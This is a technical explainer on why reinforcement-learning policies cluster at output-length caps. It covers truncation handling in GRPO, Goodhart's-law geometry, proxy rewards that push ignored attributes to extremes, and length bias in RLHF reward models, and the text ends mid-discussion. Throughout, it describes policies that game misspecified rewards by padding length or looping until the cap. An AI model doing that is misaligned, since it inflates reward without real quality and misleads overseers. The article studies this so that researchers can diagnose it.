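# Why policies trained by reinforcement learning pile up at the caps on their output

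## Caps on a model's output and what it means to pile up at one

Reinforcement learning trains a model by having it produce outputs, scoring them, and making the higher-scoring ones more likely. Engineers who train language models this way set caps, which are hard upper limits on how much the model may produce in one attempt. A cap can apply to tokens of text (words or fragments of words), calls to tools such as a search engine, or turns in a longer task. During training, the attempts often grow until many of them end at the cap or just short of it. A pile-up is a concentration of attempts there beyond what a smooth distribution would produce. It is sometimes a symptom of reward misspecification, a gap between the outputs that score highly and the outputs the designers want. Pile-ups also have other causes, some of them harmless, and a low enough cap will produce one before any training.

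A histogram of answer lengths makes the pattern visible. In *QiMeng-CodeV-R1* (2025), which trained a model to write Verilog, a language for describing computer chips, the histogram shifted toward longer answers after reinforcement learning, under a cap of 16,384 tokens for prompt and answer together. In *SHAPE*, Ai, Shan and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on mathematics and let it write up to about 32,000 tokens. Most answers were short, with a long tail of longer ones. With GRPO, a common training algorithm, the tail rose into a spike close to the limit on hard contest problems.

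### Policies, rollouts and rewards

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step, it gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary, based on the prompt and the text so far, and the software draws one. Researchers call the model the policy when they treat it as a rule for assigning these probabilities. Drawing continues until the policy produces an end-of-sequence token, which marks the answer as complete, or until the text reaches the maximum length, or cap. Each attempt sampled during training is a rollout, or a trajectory when it runs over many turns. Truncation occurs when the cap ends a rollout before the policy does.

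*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, points out that in older reinforcement learning the environment usually ends an attempt, either because the game is over or because the step budget runs out. A language model's policy ends its own output by producing a stop token, which training can make more or less likely, like any other token.

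The reward is a number that scores the rollout, usually once, at the end. One main source is a reward model, a second network used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People or automated judges compare pairs of outputs, and engineers train the reward model to give the preferred output the higher score. The usual formula sets the probability that a judge prefers output A to B at 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)), where r_A and r_B are their scores. The other main source is a program that checks the answer, which gives a verifiable reward without a reward model. *DAPO* (2025), an open training system for mathematical reasoning, gives a reward of 1 if the final answer matches the reference and −1 otherwise.

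A reward model's scores can depend on length because of the judges' preferences or the model's own errors. A plain correctness check depends on length only through whether the answer arrives before the cap. Trainers can also reward length directly. In *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length* (2025), a reward that added the answer's length, as a fraction of the maximum, to its correctness raised the truncation rate (the share of rollouts that the cap cuts off) to 52.9% by step 54. That pile-up is easier to explain than those that occur when the reward has no explicit length term.

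Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) has the policy attempt the same problem several times and compares the rewards. The advantage of each attempt, or rollout, is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose that, of four rollouts, A finishes with the right answer, B and C finish with wrong ones, and D hits the cap before answering. If a correct answer earns 1 and everything else 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. A's advantage is then +1.73, and B, C and D each get −0.58. The update makes every token in A more likely and every token in the other three less likely. If all four had earned the same reward, every advantage would be zero and the policy would learn nothing from the group.

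Many set-ups also subtract a KL penalty, which grows as the policy's token probabilities move away from those of a frozen reference model, usually the model as it was before training. *DAPO* leaves the penalty out because training for long reasoning is meant to move the policy far from where it began.

### Why caps exist

One reason to cap output is to save memory. Standard language models relate each token to all the earlier ones, so the work can grow with the square of the length, and practitioners often limit the text to a fixed window that their hardware can handle. Caps also limit the computation used in training. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Unpacking the Compute Efficiency of Strong-to-Weak OPD against GRPO*, count ten arithmetic operations per model parameter for each token generated in GRPO training: two to generate the token, two to recompute its probability and six for the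 update. A model with 4 billion parameters therefore needs about 40 billion operations per token, or about 290 trillion for one rollout of 7,168 tokens, the cap in many of their runs.

A cap also limits waiting time. When a system finishes a whole batch of rollouts before it updates, the few longest ones largely determine the wait. In *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report*, He, Liu and colleagues (2025) began one run with a cap of 8K tokens (about 8,000) and later raised it to 16K. That run reached the same accuracy as one capped at 16K throughout and saved about 100 training hours over 1,000 steps.

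These reasons have little to do with how many tokens a given problem needs, and the same cap can truncate very different shares of the answers on different tasks. *Learn to Reason Efficiently with Adaptive Length-based Reward Shaping* (2025) reports that more than 75% of answers to problems from the AIME, a hard American mathematics contest, ran past 8,192 tokens, compared with 15% for MATH500, an easier set. He and colleagues found about 40% of rollouts truncated in the opening steps of their 8K run, when the new reward had had little time to take effect. One can therefore conclude little from a large share of outputs at the cap without comparing it with the share before training.

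Training can also reduce the share of outputs that reach the cap. In *GlyphBench* (2026), reinforcement learning cut the truncation rate on a separate set of reasoning problems from 22.55% to 6.54% at a cap of 32K tokens, while average length fell from about 12,100 tokens to 7,700.

### Four treatments of a rollout that reaches the cap

The trainer has to decide what rollout D is worth, and there are four usual choices.

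The trainer can score a truncated response by running the ordinary grader on the unfinished text. A reward model will return a number for any text, and an answer checker may also find something to grade. The checker in *Cross-Tokenizer On-Policy Distillation via Byte-Prefix Marginalization* (2026) reads the last boxed expression in a response, so a rollout cut off while checking a result it had already boxed could get credit.

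The trainer can give an unfinished rollout zero reward. He et al. do this, and they acknowledge that the zero applies even to a rollout that would have been correct if it had finished. A rollout with zero reward can still affect the update. In the example, D's advantage is negative whenever another rollout in its group scores above zero.

If wrong answers earn zero, a negative reward for truncated rollouts makes being cut off at the cap worse than answering incorrectly. *DAPO* penalizes truncated rollouts by default.

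Masking, which many papers call overlong filtering, leaves the truncated rollout out of the update. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) presents the choice as one between masking and a negative reward. He et al. distinguish two versions of masking. In one, the truncated rollout is also left out of the group's mean and standard deviation. In the other, it still counts toward both but receives no update of its own.

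Worked through for the same four rollouts, the choices give these advantages:

| Treatment of D | A (right) | B and C (wrong) | D (cut off) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scored as it stands, with a correct answer found in the text | +1.00 | −1.00 | +1.00 |
| Zero | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| Negative reward of −1 | +1.41 | 0 | −1.41 |
| Masked, D left out of the mean | +1.41 | −0.71 | no update |
| Masked, D counted in the mean as zero | +1.73 | −0.58 | no update |

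How D is treated changes the updates for rollouts that never came near the cap. If D gets a negative reward, the lowest in the group, a wrong answer that finishes on time becomes average, and training stops discouraging it. Some trainers add a length penalty that starts before the cap. In *DAPO*, it begins 4,096 tokens before the 20,480-token maximum and grows from there. The penalty also applies to rollouts that finish, so it is a change to the reward and not a fifth way of handling truncation.

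### Three kinds of rollout behind one spike

The last bar of a histogram of output lengths can contain rollouts that would have finished if the cap hadn't cut them off, rollouts that finished just inside the cap, and rollouts stuck in repetition that might never have ended.

In the simplest case, the limit cuts off work in progress, and raising the limit reveals this. In *Inherited, Not Invented* (2026), about half of one model's responses reached a limit of 3,072 tokens, but only about a fifth reached 8,192. Roughly three in five of the responses that hit the lower limit would evidently have ended by themselves with more room. The fifth of responses that reached the higher limit could be longer work or loops, and their length doesn't show which.

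Responses that finish just inside the cap suggest that the policy has adapted to it. In *DLER* (2025), where truncation was the only pressure towards brevity, average length dropped quickly and then climbed until the policy was using its full token budget. An average is weak evidence about the shape of a distribution, but if a policy had learned to fill its budget and stop in time, a histogram of its response lengths would have a bar at the cap with hardly any truncated responses in it.

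A model that repeats itself until it reaches the cap produces the same spike in a length histogram as one that reaches the cap for other reasons. Ai and colleagues interpret the spike in their GRPO results as repetition, with the model failing to find a solution and babbling until the cutoff. That is plausible on hard problems, but a length histogram cannot establish it.

The truncation rate, taken from the recorded reason for stopping, and a repetition rate together distinguish the three. Most generation software logs whether a rollout ended with its end-of-sequence token or ran out of length. *LatentMD* (2026), a benchmark of formatting errors, uses this record to exclude truncated outputs, including some from Gemini 2.5 Flash that repeated a single character up to the limit. Token counts are a poor substitute for this record. Chen, Zhou and Hu (2026), in *Phase-Conditioned Reward Shaping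 for Token-Efficient LLM Reasoning*, found 12% to 14% of answers at or above a 16,384-token cap in the two models they compared most closely. They warn that a count at the cap does not verify why the answer stopped, and 87 of their recorded answers slightly exceeded the cap.

To detect repetition, Luo, Chuang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying OPD*, compress the last 10,000 characters of each long rollout with an ordinary file-compression routine and count the rollout as repetitive if the text shrinks by more than a factor of ten. The threshold is strict and would miss a loop that began late, so the measured rate is best treated as a minimum. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) reports the average length of only those answers that stopped normally. If overall length rises while this average stays flat, the growth comes from rollouts that did not stop normally.

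Luo and colleagues' runs show why both the truncation rate and the repetition rate are necessary. They studied on-policy distillation, in which a student model writes the rollouts and a fixed teacher model scores each token by its probability under the teacher relative to the student. Early on, the cap cut off about half of the rollouts from their smallest student, yet almost none were repetitive. Then, within about 30 steps, truncation rose towards 100% and repetition to between 30% and 60%. A chart of truncation alone would have shown the pile-up growing but missed its change in kind, from rollouts that rarely repeated themselves to rollouts that often did.

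Liu and colleagues saw outputs reach the cap even faster. With a teacher the same size as the student, 96% of rollouts were hitting the 7,168-token cap by step 9, and practically all of them from step 19 on. The same student trained with GRPO ended at an average of 3,813 tokens. The distillation objective has no explicit length term, yet on test problems the students wrote more than twice as much as the teachers they were trained to match. Luo and colleagues attribute this behaviour to repeated tokens receiving larger advantages than ordinary ones, so that each loop made further loops more likely. This misspecified reward favours repetition directly, and longer outputs are a consequence.

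An error in calculating the teacher's probabilities could also push a policy to the cap. *Cross-Tokenizer On-Policy Distillation via Byte-Prefix Marginalization* deals with students and teachers that divide text into tokens differently. In its worked example, the student writes the marker that closes its reasoning as one token, and the teacher writes it as three. Multiplying the teacher's probabilities for the three tokens gives about 0.60. A simpler conversion that uses only the first of them gives the student's token a probability near zero. Training would then teach the student never to close its reasoning, regardless of the probability the teacher actually assigns to the full marker.

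### Hidden, relocated or fixed

A cap guarantees only that the quantity it counts stays within a limit. The excess that engineers wanted to remove can have three possible outcomes.

The excess is hidden if it returns when engineers raise the cap. To test for this, they continue training the same policy with the same reward under a higher cap, and track both the capped quantity and the quality of the work. If rollouts grow towards the new cap without getting better, the old cap was holding back a pressure to produce more. Growth alone doesn't show excess, because the added output may improve the work. When He and colleagues raised the cap from 8K to 16K tokens, length and accuracy began rising together, and tokens that improve accuracy are not excess. Raising the cap only at test time is a weaker check, since a policy that has learned to stop early may keep doing so even though further training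 with the same reward would soon change that.

The excess has relocated if it appears in a quantity the cap does not count. A policy with a limit on tool calls might pack several queries into each call or write far more text between calls, and one with a limit on tokens per turn might take more turns. Engineers can detect this only if they were logging those other quantities before they imposed the cap.

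The excess is fixed if, after further training under a higher cap, the rollouts stay about as short as they were, the uncounted quantities stay level, and results on fresh problems are at least as good. The condition on quality is needed because a policy could pass the other two tests by collapsing to the floor. In this opposite failure, the policy drifts towards the least output allowed, such as making no tool calls.

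## What optimisation theory predicts at a cap

If each extra token adds the same amount to the reward, the best policy under a cap uses every token the cap allows. If the benefit of extra tokens shrinks, the best length may lie below the cap or beyond it. Optimisation theory makes both statements exact and lets us work out how much a pile-up implies about the reward.

### Linear rewards and corner solutions

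Suppose a reward adds 0.002 for each token and subtracts 0.05 for each tool call, and a rollout may contain at most 1,000 tokens and five calls. The possible rollouts fill a rectangle with tokens on one axis and calls on the other. At its corners the reward is 0 (no tokens, no calls), 2 (1,000 tokens, no calls), −0.25 (no tokens, five calls) and 1.75 (1,000 tokens, five calls). The best rollout has 1,000 tokens and no calls, because adding a token or removing a call always raises the reward. A single reward can therefore push token counts up to their cap and tool calls down to zero.

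The same holds for any polytope, a bounded region with flat sides. Every point in a polytope is a weighted average of the corners. If the objective is linear, its value at any point is the same weighted average of the corner values, and an average can't exceed the largest number in it. Some corner is therefore at least as good as every other point. An optimum that lies only in the interior requires a curved objective, such as one with a benefit that shrinks as output grows. In control engineering, this reasoning leads to "bang-bang" control, which switches between the extremes of the allowed range.

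Expected reward is also linear in the probabilities that a policy gives to complete outputs, whatever the shape of the reward. If three outputs score 0.2, 0.9 and 0.4, the expected reward is a weighted average of those scores, and the policy maximises it by always producing the second. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the tendency of trained policies to settle on a few outcomes to this objective, with the KL penalty only opposing that tendency. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that a weak KL penalty can concentrate a policy on ever fewer correct outputs if the model cannot represent the ideal distribution over all of them. The favoured output can be of any length, so policies pile up at a cap only if the longest outputs score best.

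### Goodhart's law as movement in a polytope

Goodhart's law is the informal principle that a measure stops being a good one when people start optimising it. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains it with the geometry of linear objectives. In the paper, the proxy reward is the one used in training, and the true reward is the one the designers want.

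Their construction represents each policy in an environment with finitely many states and actions as a point. The point's coordinates are the policy's occupancy measure, which is how often the policy takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. The points for all policies form a polytope, and its corners all come from policies that never randomise. A policy's expected total reward is the sum of its coordinates, each multiplied by the reward for that state and action. Each reward is therefore a linear function on the polytope and has a direction in which it rises fastest.

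A square illustrates what happens when training follows the proxy. Let x and y each run from 0 to 1, let the proxy be x + 0.3y and let the true reward be x − 0.3y. Training starts at (0, 0) and moves in the direction that raises the proxy fastest, which takes it to (1, 0.3). The true reward has risen from 0 to 0.91. At this point x can't increase any further but y still adds to the proxy, so training moves along that side of the square towards (1, 1). The proxy rises from 1.09 to 1.3 while the true reward falls to 0.7.

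The true reward can fall along a face only if the angle between the proxy and true directions is larger than the angle between the proxy direction and the perpendicular to the face. Here the angles are about 33° and 17°, so the condition is met. If the proxy is close enough to the true reward, moving along the face does no harm.

Karwowski and colleagues measured how often the decline occurs in small artificial environments, including grids, trees and randomly generated systems, with randomly drawn pairs of rewards. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of their experiments. This frequency depends on how they drew the environments and rewards, so it isn't an estimate for language models, but it shows that an imperfect proxy often causes no such decline.

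They also derive a rule for stopping before the decline. If designers know that the true reward lies within an angle θ of the proxy, they should stop training when the gain in proxy reward per unit of distance falls below sin θ times the length of the proxy's direction vector. In the square, that threshold is about 0.57. The gain per unit is 1.04 on the way to the side and 0.3 along it, so the rule stops training at (1, 0.3), where the true reward is 0.91.

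The rule prevented the decline in every experiment. But it stops optimisation as soon as any true reward within the angle could fall, even though most of these rewards would have kept rising. The average loss was between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the environment. The rule also requires a bound on the angle, which the designers may not know.

A policy lies on a face of this polytope when it never takes some action in some state, because the inequalities that define the faces require only that no occupancy be negative. For a language model, the state is the prompt plus the text so far, and the action is the next token. One face would contain the policies that never write the stop token after a particular passage. A token cap is not one of these faces, because it removes all longer texts from the environment and so changes the polytope itself. A policy that always runs to the cap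 lies on many faces of the new polytope, but so does one that always stops at token 300. The geometry explains how the true reward can start to fall after an early rise, but it does not predict that this will happen at a cap.

A limit on average length would add a face to the polytope of occupancies, because average length without discounting is a sum of occupancies. *LACONIC* (2026) trains a policy under such a limit, which lets hard problems take more tokens than easy ones as long as the mean stays within budget. Even if the policy meets the limit exactly, its rollout lengths need not pile up there, because individual rollouts can be shorter or longer than the mean.

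### Attributes that the reward leaves out

The computer scientist Stuart Russell wrote in *Of myths and moonshine* (2014) that when an objective depends on only some of a system's variables, the optimiser "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". This is dangerous when people care about one of those variables. Russell was discussing highly capable AI whose objective only partly matches human values, as AI Impacts' *Stuart Russell's description of AI risk* explains, but the remark applies to optimisation in general.

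In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model a world with several attributes, and people want more of each. Each attribute has a minimum, and limited resources prevent all of them from rising together. The proxy being optimised increases with some attributes and ignores the rest. They prove that if optimising the proxy settles on a final state, every ignored attribute is at its minimum there (Theorem 1).

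The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that at the optimum, an attribute the proxy omits were above its minimum. Reducing that attribute slightly would free some resources without lowering the proxy. Using those resources to increase an attribute the proxy includes would raise the proxy, so the state could not have been the optimum.

Their example is a recommendation system with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The true utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares may not exceed 100. Suppose each attribute starts at 5 and cannot fall below zero, and the proxy counts only revenue and engagement. Optimising the proxy raises those two to about 7.07 each and lowers the other two to zero. The proxy rises from 10 to 14.1, while the true utility falls from 20 to 14.1.

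Reaching the minimum is not always harmful, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell say that the outcome of Theorem 1 "may not even be suboptimal". Their Theorem 2 shows that harm is certain under roughly two conditions. Pushing the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or undesirable, and the minimum of at least one ignored attribute must be low enough. Optimisation then eventually takes true utility below any given level.

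Theorem 1 applies to a cap if we treat the number of unused tokens as an attribute, which reaches its minimum of zero when a rollout hits the cap. The theorem predicts that rollouts will use every token if the designers value brevity, the reward omits it, and extra tokens increase something the reward includes. Without the last condition, using more tokens doesn't raise the reward, and the final step of the proof fails. A lower cap limits the harm by shortening the longest possible rollout, but the incentive to use every token remains.

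*Edge instantiation*, an essay on extreme solutions, gives an example of the same kind of trade. An optimiser that maximises the number of smiling faces makes each face as small as possible, because smaller faces leave material for more of them.

Russell's "often" leaves room for exceptions. *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*, a post on the Alignment Forum, replies that a system is likely to push other variables to extremes when the variables in its objective must reach unusual values, but that this is less obvious when ordinary values will do. For example, a factory system told to make 15 widgets has little reason to disturb anything else if efficient methods already yield 15. The post adds that this may not hold if output varies at random and the penalty is the squared distance from 15. The expected penalty is then the variance plus the squared error of the mean, so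 the system gains by pushing the variance unusually low even when the mean is exactly 15.

A correctness reward can also favour longer outputs. A policy that is 95% sure of its answer can still raise its expected reward by checking its work again, even if the answer is already right and needs no more tokens. If there is no penalty per token, even a tiny gain favours continuing.

Theorem 1 covers only rewards that ignore some attribute entirely. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) reports Neth's objection that proxies that respond to every attribute but are simpler than human values deserve study too. The paper gives conditions under which such a proxy is still catastrophic. For length, the equivalent is a reward that penalises tokens, but too weakly.

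### A worked example in which the reward pays for length

The arguments so far describe where an unrestrained optimiser ends up. Adding a KL penalty lets us predict the full distribution of output lengths, including the share of outputs at the cap.

Let π₀(y) be the probability that the reference model, here called the base policy, gives to output y. Let R(y) be the reward and β the coefficient on the KL penalty. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the best policy by the usual method for optimisation under a constraint, the constraint being that the probabilities sum to one. Setting the derivative for each output to zero gives log π(y) = log π₀(y) + R(y)/β + a constant, and therefore

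π(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp(R(y)/β).

The best policy is thus the base policy with each output's probability multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces this formula to the Boltzmann distribution in physics and to control theory of the 2000s. *DRPO* (2025) derives it for a reward on the length of correct answers, and *Length Value Model* (2026) uses the same kind of weighting to favour tokens that lead to shorter completions.

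Suppose the reward is only a fixed amount per token. All outputs of length L then receive the same factor, exp(cL), where c is the reward per token divided by β. The reward and β affect the policy only through this ratio. Doubling every reward doubles c, so two reward models that rank all outputs identically can produce different policies if their scales differ, as *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) points out. GRPO complicates this because it divides by the group's standard deviation, which removes the reward's scale before the penalty is applied.

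Suppose the base policy has a 0.005 probability of stopping at each token and the cap is 1,000 tokens. Because the chance of stopping is constant, outputs become exponentially rarer as they get longer. *Think Longer to Explore Deeper* (2026) proves a similar bound for any model whose chance of stopping never falls below some positive level. A real policy's chance of stopping varies, and it may be almost zero when the policy is caught in a loop.

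An output reaches the cap if the policy continues 999 times in a row, which has probability 0.995^999, or about 0.67%. To include the reward, let r = 0.995 · e^c. This is the factor by which the weight of an output changes with each extra token: the chance of continuing reduces it and the reward increases it. After cancelling a factor common to all lengths, the share at the cap is

r^999 / [0.005 · (1 + r + r² + … + r^998) + r^999].

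The first term in the denominator adds up the outputs that stop earlier. Longer outputs have less weight when r is below 1 and more when r is above 1, in which case the distribution rises all the way to the cap. r equals 1 when c = −ln 0.995, or almost exactly 0.005. Then every length below the cap is about equally likely, the sum is about 999, and the share at the cap is about 1/(0.005 · 999 + 1), or 17%.

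For c = 0.01, r is about 1.005 and r^999 is about 146. The sum is about 28,970, which multiplied by 0.005 gives 144.8, so the share is 146/(144.8 + 146), or 50%. The other rows are calculated in the same way.

| c | Share at a cap of 1,000 | Share at a cap of 2,000 | Mean length at 1,000 | Mean length at 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7% | 0.004% | 199 | 200 |
| 0.0025 | 4% | 0.3% | 340 | 390 |
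| 0.005 | 17% | 9% | 580 | 1,090 |
| 0.01 | 50% | 50% | 900 | 1,900 |
| 0.02 | 75% | 75% | 980 | 1,980 |

With no reward for length, doubling the cap cuts the share of outputs that reach it from about one in 150 to one in 22,000. With c = 0.01, half of the outputs still reach the cap, and the mean length more than doubles. Well above the threshold, the share at the cap is close to 1 − 0.005/c, which doesn't depend on the cap's value. The distribution near the cap keeps its shape and moves with the cap. As c grows without limit, the share approaches one, which is the corner solution again. A system such as *DAPO*, which drops the KL penalty, has nothing in its objective to prevent this if its reward favours length.

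A reward can be badly wrong without producing a pile-up, so relying on the last bar alone can miss the problem. In the row for c = 0.0025, the reward increases with length and depends on nothing else. It has raised the mean from about 200 tokens to 340, but only 4% of outputs reach the cap, and almost none do when the cap is raised.

*Cliff* (2026) notes that length depends on the stop token's probability at each position. At c = 0.01, the optimal policy stops at its first token with probability of about 0.00002, compared with 0.005 for the base policy. The probability rises to about 0.002 when 100 tokens are left and approaches 0.005 at the end. A trained network could match this exactly only if it tracked its distance from the cap, so real length histograms should follow the prediction loosely.

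The example also assumes that truncated rollouts keep their reward. Only one in 200 outputs at the cap ends with a stop token, so nearly all of the pile-up is truncation. If the trainer gave truncated rollouts zero reward, the best policy would write almost to the limit and then stop, and the same incentive would make completed answers pile up at or just below the cap.

### A worked example in which the reward is right

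Suppose the true value of writing L tokens is 1 − exp(−L/300) − 0.0005L. The benefit, 1 − exp(−L/300), rises quickly and then levels off, while the last term subtracts 0.0005 for each token. The reward equals this true value, so it is not misspecified.

The marginal reward, meaning the change in reward from one more token, is (1/300) · exp(−L/300) − 0.0005. It reaches zero when exp(−L/300) = 0.15, which gives L = 300 · ln(1/0.15), or about 569 tokens. The net reward at that length is 0.850 − 0.285 = 0.565.

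Under a cap of 1,000, the best policy stops near token 569 and the cap has no effect. Under a cap of 400, the best policy uses all 400 tokens because the marginal reward is still positive there. Its net value is 0.736 − 0.200 = 0.536. Outputs pile up at 400 because the cap is too low for the task, and the designers would do better to raise it.

Real training data mix problems of different difficulty, so only some outputs pile up at the cap. If the 300 in the formula becomes 100, 200, 300 and 600 for four equally common kinds of problem, the best lengths are about 300, 461, 569 and 722 tokens. A cap of 400 limits the three harder kinds but not the easiest, so three quarters of the outputs sit at the cap and a quarter sit well below it. With a cap of 1,000, no outputs sit at the cap. The histogram at 400 looks much like one from a reward that increases with length.

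### The shadow price of a cap

A cap's shadow price, a term from economics, is how much the best attainable reward rises when the cap is raised by one unit. In the second example, the shadow price at a cap of 400 tokens is 0.00088 − 0.0005, or about 0.00038 per token. It falls to 0.00013 at 500 tokens and is zero from 569 tokens upwards.

In the first example, where the objective is reward minus the KL penalty, the shadow price is very nearly the share of outputs at the cap times the reward per token. Raising the cap by one token helps only the outputs that have reached it, and each of those gains the reward for one token. At c = 0.01, with half the outputs at the cap, the shadow price is half the reward per token. At c = 0 it is zero, although 0.7% of outputs still reach the cap, as they did before training.

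The same quantity appears when engineers limit averages. *CLAUSE* (2025), which trains agents to answer questions from a graph of facts, sets average budgets for tokens, delay and the number of links in the graph. Training adjusts a multiplier for each budget, and at the optimum the multiplier equals the gain in accuracy per unit of extra budget. LACONIC's multiplier likewise penalises every token. A hard cap doesn't penalise tokens within the limit, so it doesn't encourage shorter answers to easy problems.

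*Batched Contextual Reinforcement* (2026) gives a model a reason to use fewer tokens by having it solve several problems within one limit, for instance three problems in 5,120 tokens. The reward does not penalise tokens used within the limit, but tokens used on an early problem are unavailable for later ones. The shadow price of the shared limit therefore acts like a length penalty within each attempt.

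### What a pile-up proves, and the test that raises the cap

If training has followed the reward, a pile-up larger than the base policy's means that the marginal reward is positive at the cap, since the policy could have stopped earlier. This is true in both worked examples, although the reward is wrong in one and right in the other. The pile-up therefore can't prove that the reward is misspecified, because that depends on what the extra tokens are worth to the designers.

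*Cliff* shows that, under GRPO with a correctness reward, a group of rollouts pushes the policy towards longer outputs when its correct rollouts are longer on average than its incorrect ones, and towards shorter outputs when they are shorter. The result assumes that every token in a rollout gets the same advantage. Under that assumption, training amplifies a correlation between length and correctness in the policy's own samples. Other ways of weighting tokens, or errors in the training signal such as those that favour repeated text, can lengthen outputs even when the reward does not favour longer ones.

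Raising the cap helps distinguish a low cap from a wrong reward. The table compares three policies, using the benefit and cost from the second example. One is trained on the right reward, one on a reward that subtracts only 0.0001 per token (a fifth of the true cost), and one on a reward that subtracts nothing for length. The table gives the length each policy would choose, with the true net value of that length in brackets.

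| Reward used in training | Cap of 400 | Cap of 1,000 | Cap of 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charges the true cost | 400 (0.536) | 569 (0.565) | 569 (0.565) |
| Charges a fifth of it | 400 (0.536) | 1,000 (0.464) | 1,052 (0.444) |
| Charges nothing | 400 (0.536) | 1,000 (0.464) | 2,000 (−0.001) |

With a cap of 400 tokens, the three policies behave identically, so no amount of data collected under that cap could distinguish them. When the cap is raised to 1,000, the policy with the right reward stops short of it and improves. The other two still write up to the cap, and both produce less true value for the designers than they did at 400. The lower cap had therefore hidden the fault in their rewards and limited the harm it caused.

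At a cap of 2,000 tokens, the policy whose reward penalises length too little settles at 1,052 tokens and no longer piles up, but it still writes too much. Someone who looked only at the histogram might conclude that the only fault was a cap of 1,000 that was too low. The reward is a proxy of the kind Neth had in mind, which counts every attribute but gives one the wrong weight. A check on quality would reveal this fault only if it counted length against the output. A check on accuracy alone would favour the policies that write too much, because the benefit term keeps rising with length, from 0.736 at 400 tokens to 0.964 at 1,000. If the designers really don't mind how many tokens a policy uses, then the reward with no length penalty is the right one, and its pile-up is not a fault at any cap.

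The test also requires that the rest of the reward stay the same when the cap moves. Some rewards depend on the cap, like the one in *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length* that rewards length as a fraction of the maximum. Doubling the cap halves such a reward per token. In the first example, this would lower c from 0.01 to 0.005 and the share at the cap from 50% to 9%. The pile-up would seem to have mostly gone, although the policy was still rewarded only for length and its mean output had risen from 900 to 1,090 tokens. Experiments that move the cap are easier to interpret when researchers report the reward per token, or at least how outputs near the limit are rewarded.

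The absence of a pile-up doesn't prove that the cap is high enough either. *The Shadow Price of Reasoning* (2026) models the usefulness of reasoning as zero up to a threshold length, then rising to a peak and declining. Suppose the threshold is 500 tokens and the peak is at 800. Under a cap of 400, no allowed length helps, and allowing one more token wouldn't help either, so the shadow price is zero. With any penalty per token, the best policy would write as little as possible. Raising the cap to 450 would change nothing, but raising it to 800 would make the peak reachable. A test that moves the cap in small steps could miss the benefit of a much higher cap.

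## Experiments with reward models trained on human preferences

A reward model learns to favour long answers from its training comparisons, in which the winning answer is slightly more often the longer one. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) traced this preference from the comparisons to the trained policy. Earlier studies, including OpenAI's 2020 work on summarisation, had noticed that outputs grew longer under RLHF, but according to Singhal and colleagues, the field had mostly attributed this to the training algorithm.

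The experiments used three public datasets. WebGPT contains human judgements of answers to open-ended questions. Stack takes its preferences from upvotes on technical question-and-answer sites. RLCD has no human judges. A language model wrote both answers under contrasting instructions, such as one to be unhelpful, and the instructions determined which answer counted as preferred. Always picking the longer answer would match the recorded preference in 55.7% of WebGPT pairs, 59.6% of Stack pairs and 63.1% of RLCD pairs.

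### From a slight preference to a slope

Under the usual formula for reward models, a 55.7% preference corresponds to a score difference of ln(0.557/0.443), or about 0.23. Suppose the answers in a typical pair differ by 50 tokens and the reward model learns only a linear dependence on length. Its slope is then 0.23/50, or about 0.0046 per token. A policy that goes from 100 tokens to 230 gains about 0.6, which corresponds to a 64% preference for the longer answer. The linear relationship continues beyond the length differences in the data, so a policy can gain more reward for length than the judges' preferences implied.

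That slope is small on its own but large relative to the KL penalty. Singhal and colleagues used a KL coefficient of 0.04 in their main runs, and dividing the slope by that coefficient gives about 0.11 per token. By the reasoning of the earlier worked example, a policy averaging 100 tokens would begin to pile up at its cap at a far lower value, 0.01 per token.

Reward models depend on length more consistently than the human preferences they are trained on. Among eight answers to the same WebGPT prompt, the correlation between length and the reward model's score averaged 0.72. To find out why, Singhal and colleagues tracked how confident the reward model became about each training pair over several passes through the data. Its confidence stayed near zero for most pairs, so it had learned little from them. When it became confident, it usually favoured the longer answer, including in most of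 the pairs it got confidently wrong. Length is easy to detect, and whatever else made people prefer one WebGPT answer to another was apparently hard to learn. On unseen pairs, the reward model agreed with the human judges 61.5% of the time, only about six percentage points more often than a rule that always picks the longer answer.

A correlation measures how reliably score rises with length, but not how steeply or up to what length. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, examined the shape of the relationship by training a small network to predict a reward model's score from length alone. On a set of dialogues released by the AI company Anthropic, the predicted score rose almost in a straight line up to about 100 tokens, then flattened and in some cases dipped slightly. The outputs of a policy trained on such a reward could grow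 much longer and still settle well short of the cap.

Training lengthens answers gradually. The longer answers in each batch tend to score above expectation, so the update makes the policy more likely to continue where it could have stopped. The answers in the next batch are slightly longer, and the process repeats until extra length stops raising the reward, the KL penalty outweighs the gain, or the answers reach the cap.

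### How much of the gain came from length

Singhal and colleagues trained policies with 7 billion parameters using proximal policy optimisation (PPO). PPO is older than GRPO and compares each output's reward with another network's prediction instead of a group average. Outputs grew longer on all three datasets.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation of score with length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
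| Cap during training (tokens) | 156 | 256 | 156 |
| Mean length before training | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Mean length after training | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |

The WebGPT mean can exceed the training cap because the cap at evaluation was 256 tokens for every dataset.

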